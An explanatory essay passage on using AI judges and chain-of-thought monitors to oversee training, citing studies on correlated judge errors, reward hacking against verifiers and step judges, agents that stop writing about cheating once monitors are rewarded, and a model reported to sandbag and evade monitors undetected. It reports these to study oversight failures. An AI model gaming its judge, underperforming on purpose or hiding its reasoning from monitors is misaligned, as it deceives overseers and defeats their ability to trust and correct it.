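A judge's good record doesn't establish why it was right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known game in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. As long as the coin stayed there, tests couldn't distinguish the two habits. An assistant might similarly have learned that careful summaries tend to be long. It would score well on any set of cases where that was true, and badly once a loan model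 started writing long, careless summaries.

Defenders of tested judges can fairly reply that the assistant is easier to test than a loan decision. The officer would have to wait years to learn whether a loan to the shipping group was sound, and even then the result would depend partly on luck. She can test the assistant in an afternoon, on thousands of cases with known answers, before it affects any loan. She can repeat a case with only the nationality changed, and she can include as many hidden guarantees as she likes, although they are rare in real applications.

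These advantages matter most when the answer key reflects what she wants. In her own test, she can mark a summary wrong for hinting at nationality, even if the resulting decisions are accurate. The assistant then has a track record measured against her standard, which an outcome-trained model doesn't have. The reply is weaker if the test only measures how well the assistant picks right answers, since a judge can do that without being good at finding faulty steps.

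More testing also narrows the uncertainty about the assistant's miss rate, but only for the kinds of fault that testers thought to plant. If the assistant misses 10 of 200 planted faults, its true miss rate on such faults is probably between 3% and 9%. If it misses 500 of 10,000, the range shrinks to roughly 4.6% to 5.4%.

An AI judge might also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioural tests. Those tests examined models as agents, not judges, but a developer testing a judge would still want to make the planted cases hard to recognise.

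### Mistakes that the judge and the model have in common

A judge's average accuracy can be misleading if the judge tends to miss the mistakes that the model makes. The two may come from the same developer and have learned from much the same text. In the experiments on short-sighted training, one copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash judged another.

Take some invented numbers. A loan model gets 10% of its steps wrong, and the assistant misses 10% of wrong steps. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, 1% of all steps are wrong and get approved. Now suppose half of the model's errors come from misreading a certain kind of lease, and the assistant misreads it too. It misses all of those errors and a tenth of the rest, so the share becomes

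0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 5.5%

The officer could easily overlook the difference. If she planted a wide range of errors and few involved that kind of lease, she would still find that the assistant misses about 10%.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A lender could choose a judge from another developer, but this gives less protection than it seems to if capable models in general are converging on the same mistakes. People may miss different errors than either model does, so having them mark a sample of the model's real steps is a better test than planting errors, at least for steps they can still follow.

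### How training can change what approval means

A test measures the judge on a fixed set of steps, but training changes the steps the judge has to evaluate and makes whatever it approves more common.

The following numbers are invented as well. Before training, 2% of the steps a system proposes are bad. The judge passes 95% of good steps and 5% of bad ones. The share of approved steps that are bad is therefore

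(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11%

This is a big improvement on 2%, but the risk still adds up over long tasks. If the faults are independent, a task with 100 approved steps has about a 10% chance of containing at least one bad step.

Now suppose training against the judge changes the system until 30% of its proposals are bad steps of a kind the judge passes 95% of the time. The table also shows the effect of changing only one of these two figures.

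| Situation | Bad proposals | Bad ones the judge passes | All proposals the judge passes | Approved steps that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 5% | 93.2% | 0.11% |
| More bad steps, all of the familiar kind | 30% | 5% | 68% | 2.2% |
| No more bad steps, but a kind the judge misses | 2% | 95% | 95% | 2% |
| More bad steps, of a kind the judge misses | 30% | 95% | 95% | 30% |

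In the last row, good and bad steps pass equally often, so approval no longer indicates whether a step is good. A task with 100 approved steps now contains about 30 bad ones.

The officer might not notice that the system has learned to produce bad steps that pass, because the approval rate rises slightly, as it would if the system were improving. If the system simply got worse, the judge would reject more proposals, and the approval rate would fall from 93% to 68%. Repeating the officer's original test with the same planted errors would not reveal the problem either, because the judge has not changed and would still catch 95% of them.

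To detect the change, she needs proposals from the current system, marked by someone who can recognise the bad ones. This works well when a person can follow the steps. If nobody can, she has only the judge whose reliability is in doubt.

### Experiments in training against judges

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a verifier to accept only true claims, use far fewer resources than the work it checks, and stay accurate when a model is trained to win its approval. The paper argues that proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games can meet all three requirements, while human raters, reward models and language-model judges fail the third under enough training pressure. The paper promotes an alternative source of reward, so a strong statement of the problem helps its case.

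Its simulation shows how much an inaccurate judge costs when a system only selects from finished work. The judge picks the best-looking of N attempts, and ρ is the correlation between its scores and true quality. The average improvement in quality is

ρ × E[max_N]

where E[max_N] is how far the best of N attempts lies above the average. For bell-shaped quality scores and 4,096 attempts, this is about 3.6 standard deviations. A perfect judge obtains all of it, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 obtains about half. Further searching brings smaller and smaller gains but doesn't make the result worse.

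Training can make an opaque judge less reliable, because the model learns which of the judge's mistakes earn it high scores. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that when they optimised against a fixed reward model, its scores kept rising while quality, measured by a better standard, rose and then fell.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much the strength of the judge matters. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific tasks, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, to decide whether each answer met a list of criteria. They compared the judges' decisions with those of a panel of reference models. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge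 was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

This supports building better judges as a way to deal with the problem. But throughout training, the stronger judge also gave credit for some criteria that the reference panel marked as unmet. The panel consists of models too, so it could have missed errors the models share.

Step judges have their own weaknesses, because a model can change how it divides its work into steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports two opposite examples. When part of the reward was the average score per step, models split simple operations into many steps. For example, a solution with three sound steps and one wrong one averages 0.75. Splitting the sound part into twelve steps raises the average to 12/13, or 0.92, without improving the solution. Under a different scoring rule, models put the whole solution into a single step, because a solution earns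 a perfect score if its only step is accepted.

In a third case, models got the judge to assess something other than the task. They earned the maximum training reward while their accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. Claim (c), that errors in small steps are easier to locate, assumes that designers set the step size. Once the reward depends on the number of steps, training rewards the model for changing the size of its steps.

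Other cases are less obvious. *VeriGate* (2026) finds that wrong answers scored highly by a process reward model generally have more words and steps than wrong answers with low scores. A person short of time could make the same mistake as the model. Still, training that combined step scores with an answer checker did better than training on answers alone, especially on 280 problems from GSM8K and 2,969 from MATH on which every attempt by a small model had failed. Rewards for final answers give the small model nothing to learn from on these problems, because all its attempts earn zero. Developers therefore have a reason to keep using step judges even when they know that models can exploit them.

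Most studies detect exploitation indirectly, through later tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) detects it more directly, using decision tasks built from exact rules. A program, the exact verifier, can calculate whether a decision was right and whether each reason the model cited was relevant to it. The researchers made seven faulty verifiers, each with a flaw at one point in the reward calculation, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each. The exact verifier also scored every attempt, without affecting training, so the researchers could watch the rewarded score diverge from the true one.

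One model learned to pad its answers, and it kept doing so when the researchers moved to tasks outside the artificial set. The padding did not show in the overall F1 score, so a lender that looked only at this score would have thought the model's reasons were sound. The experiment comes closest to measuring what process supervision is supposed to protect, but it was possible only because the researchers had written the rules and could calculate which reasons mattered.

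Developers can sometimes repair a judge once they notice a problem. *Gaia2* describes using a verifier to train an agent, which learned to make the verifier accept wrong results on some search tasks. The researchers noticed and added another check, which stopped this kind of exploitation. They could compare the agent's actions with correct ones. The officer may have no such comparison for the shipping group's accounts, and she would also have to suspect a problem while the scores were going up.

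### Reading the reasoning behind a step

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Reading it is another way to catch a model that exploits its judge. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an automated monitor that reads this text and flags anything suspicious, so that people can block the action or examine it more closely. The paper warns that the text doesn't contain all of the reasoning behind a model's actions.

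Such a monitor can be weaker than the model it reads. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o read a more capable agent's chain of thought to detect reward hacking in programming tasks. It was very effective at this, and much better than a monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. Likewise, the officer might learn more from a loan model's notes than from its finished summary, if the model wrote in them that a warmer tone will get the application accepted.

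The same researchers made the monitor's findings part of the reward. With enough training, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A monitor, like a step judge, can therefore lose its value when a model is trained against it.

This conflicts with claim (d), OpenAI's 2023 argument for rewarding a chain of thought that humans endorse. Researchers who want to monitor a model's reasoning now advise leaving it out of the reward, because a model rewarded for acceptable reasoning may learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else.

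The two approaches can be combined if the written reasoning is separate from the step. The model first reasons in a private text that nobody grades, then submits a step for approval. The overseer scores only the step, as in MONA, and a monitor reads the private text for signs that the model is trying to deceive the overseer. A similar proposal in forum discussions of MONA would use the private text to catch single-step hacks, which MONA doesn't prevent. But this works only if the text stays informative, and the model may win approval more easily if it doesn't.

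OpenAI has adopted part of this separation as a guideline. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company called in September 2026 for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It wants this documentation to eventually become a safety case, a full evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that under these guidelines, automated graders shouldn't be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training.

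Companies have found it hard to guarantee that graders don't see a model's reasoning during training. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning during some of its training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out harder-to-measure effects, and it expected that enough of this grading would damage monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

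Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models.

### Is the reasoning becoming less readable?

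Early measurements were reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models are generally easier to monitor when they think for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time didn't seem to make them much harder to monitor. But on some tasks that models could do with little reasoning, the chains of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

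In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities reported on how well models can control what they write while thinking. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes one of their tests, in which a model had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The researchers tested more than 13 models, and most succeeded less than 10% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3% of chains of thought 10,000 characters long. This was good news for monitoring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it.

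OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text.

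OpenAI emphasises that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, OpenAI's detailed safety report, as saying that monitorability also fell in the standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the same report as describing a "substantial decrease". The decline therefore isn't confined to tests where testers asked for evasion, although those tests provide most of the evidence that Astra can escape detection.

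OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. The most likely explanation may well be that Astra misbehaved less. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of better behaviour when the model is also harder to monitor, for the same reason that a rising approval rate can be misleading in the invented example. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

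Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models that started out better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

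It is still unclear how reinforcement learning affects models' ability to control their reasoning. The March study found that training with checkable rewards reduced this ability by a factor of more than ten, while the November study found that reinforcement learning can improve it. Developers therefore can't assume that a result from one model or training method will hold for the next, and they may have to measure monitorability each time. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI does so during training and before deployment, and relies heavily on isolating models while it is less sure of their alignment.

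Keeping graders away from the reasoning also doesn't address changes in architecture. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of their work without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about the effect on Astra than about the precedent. If other companies take the technique further, they might build models whose reasoning steps no human can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

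In December, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before building models that exceed those limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI has not specified how the limits would be enforced.
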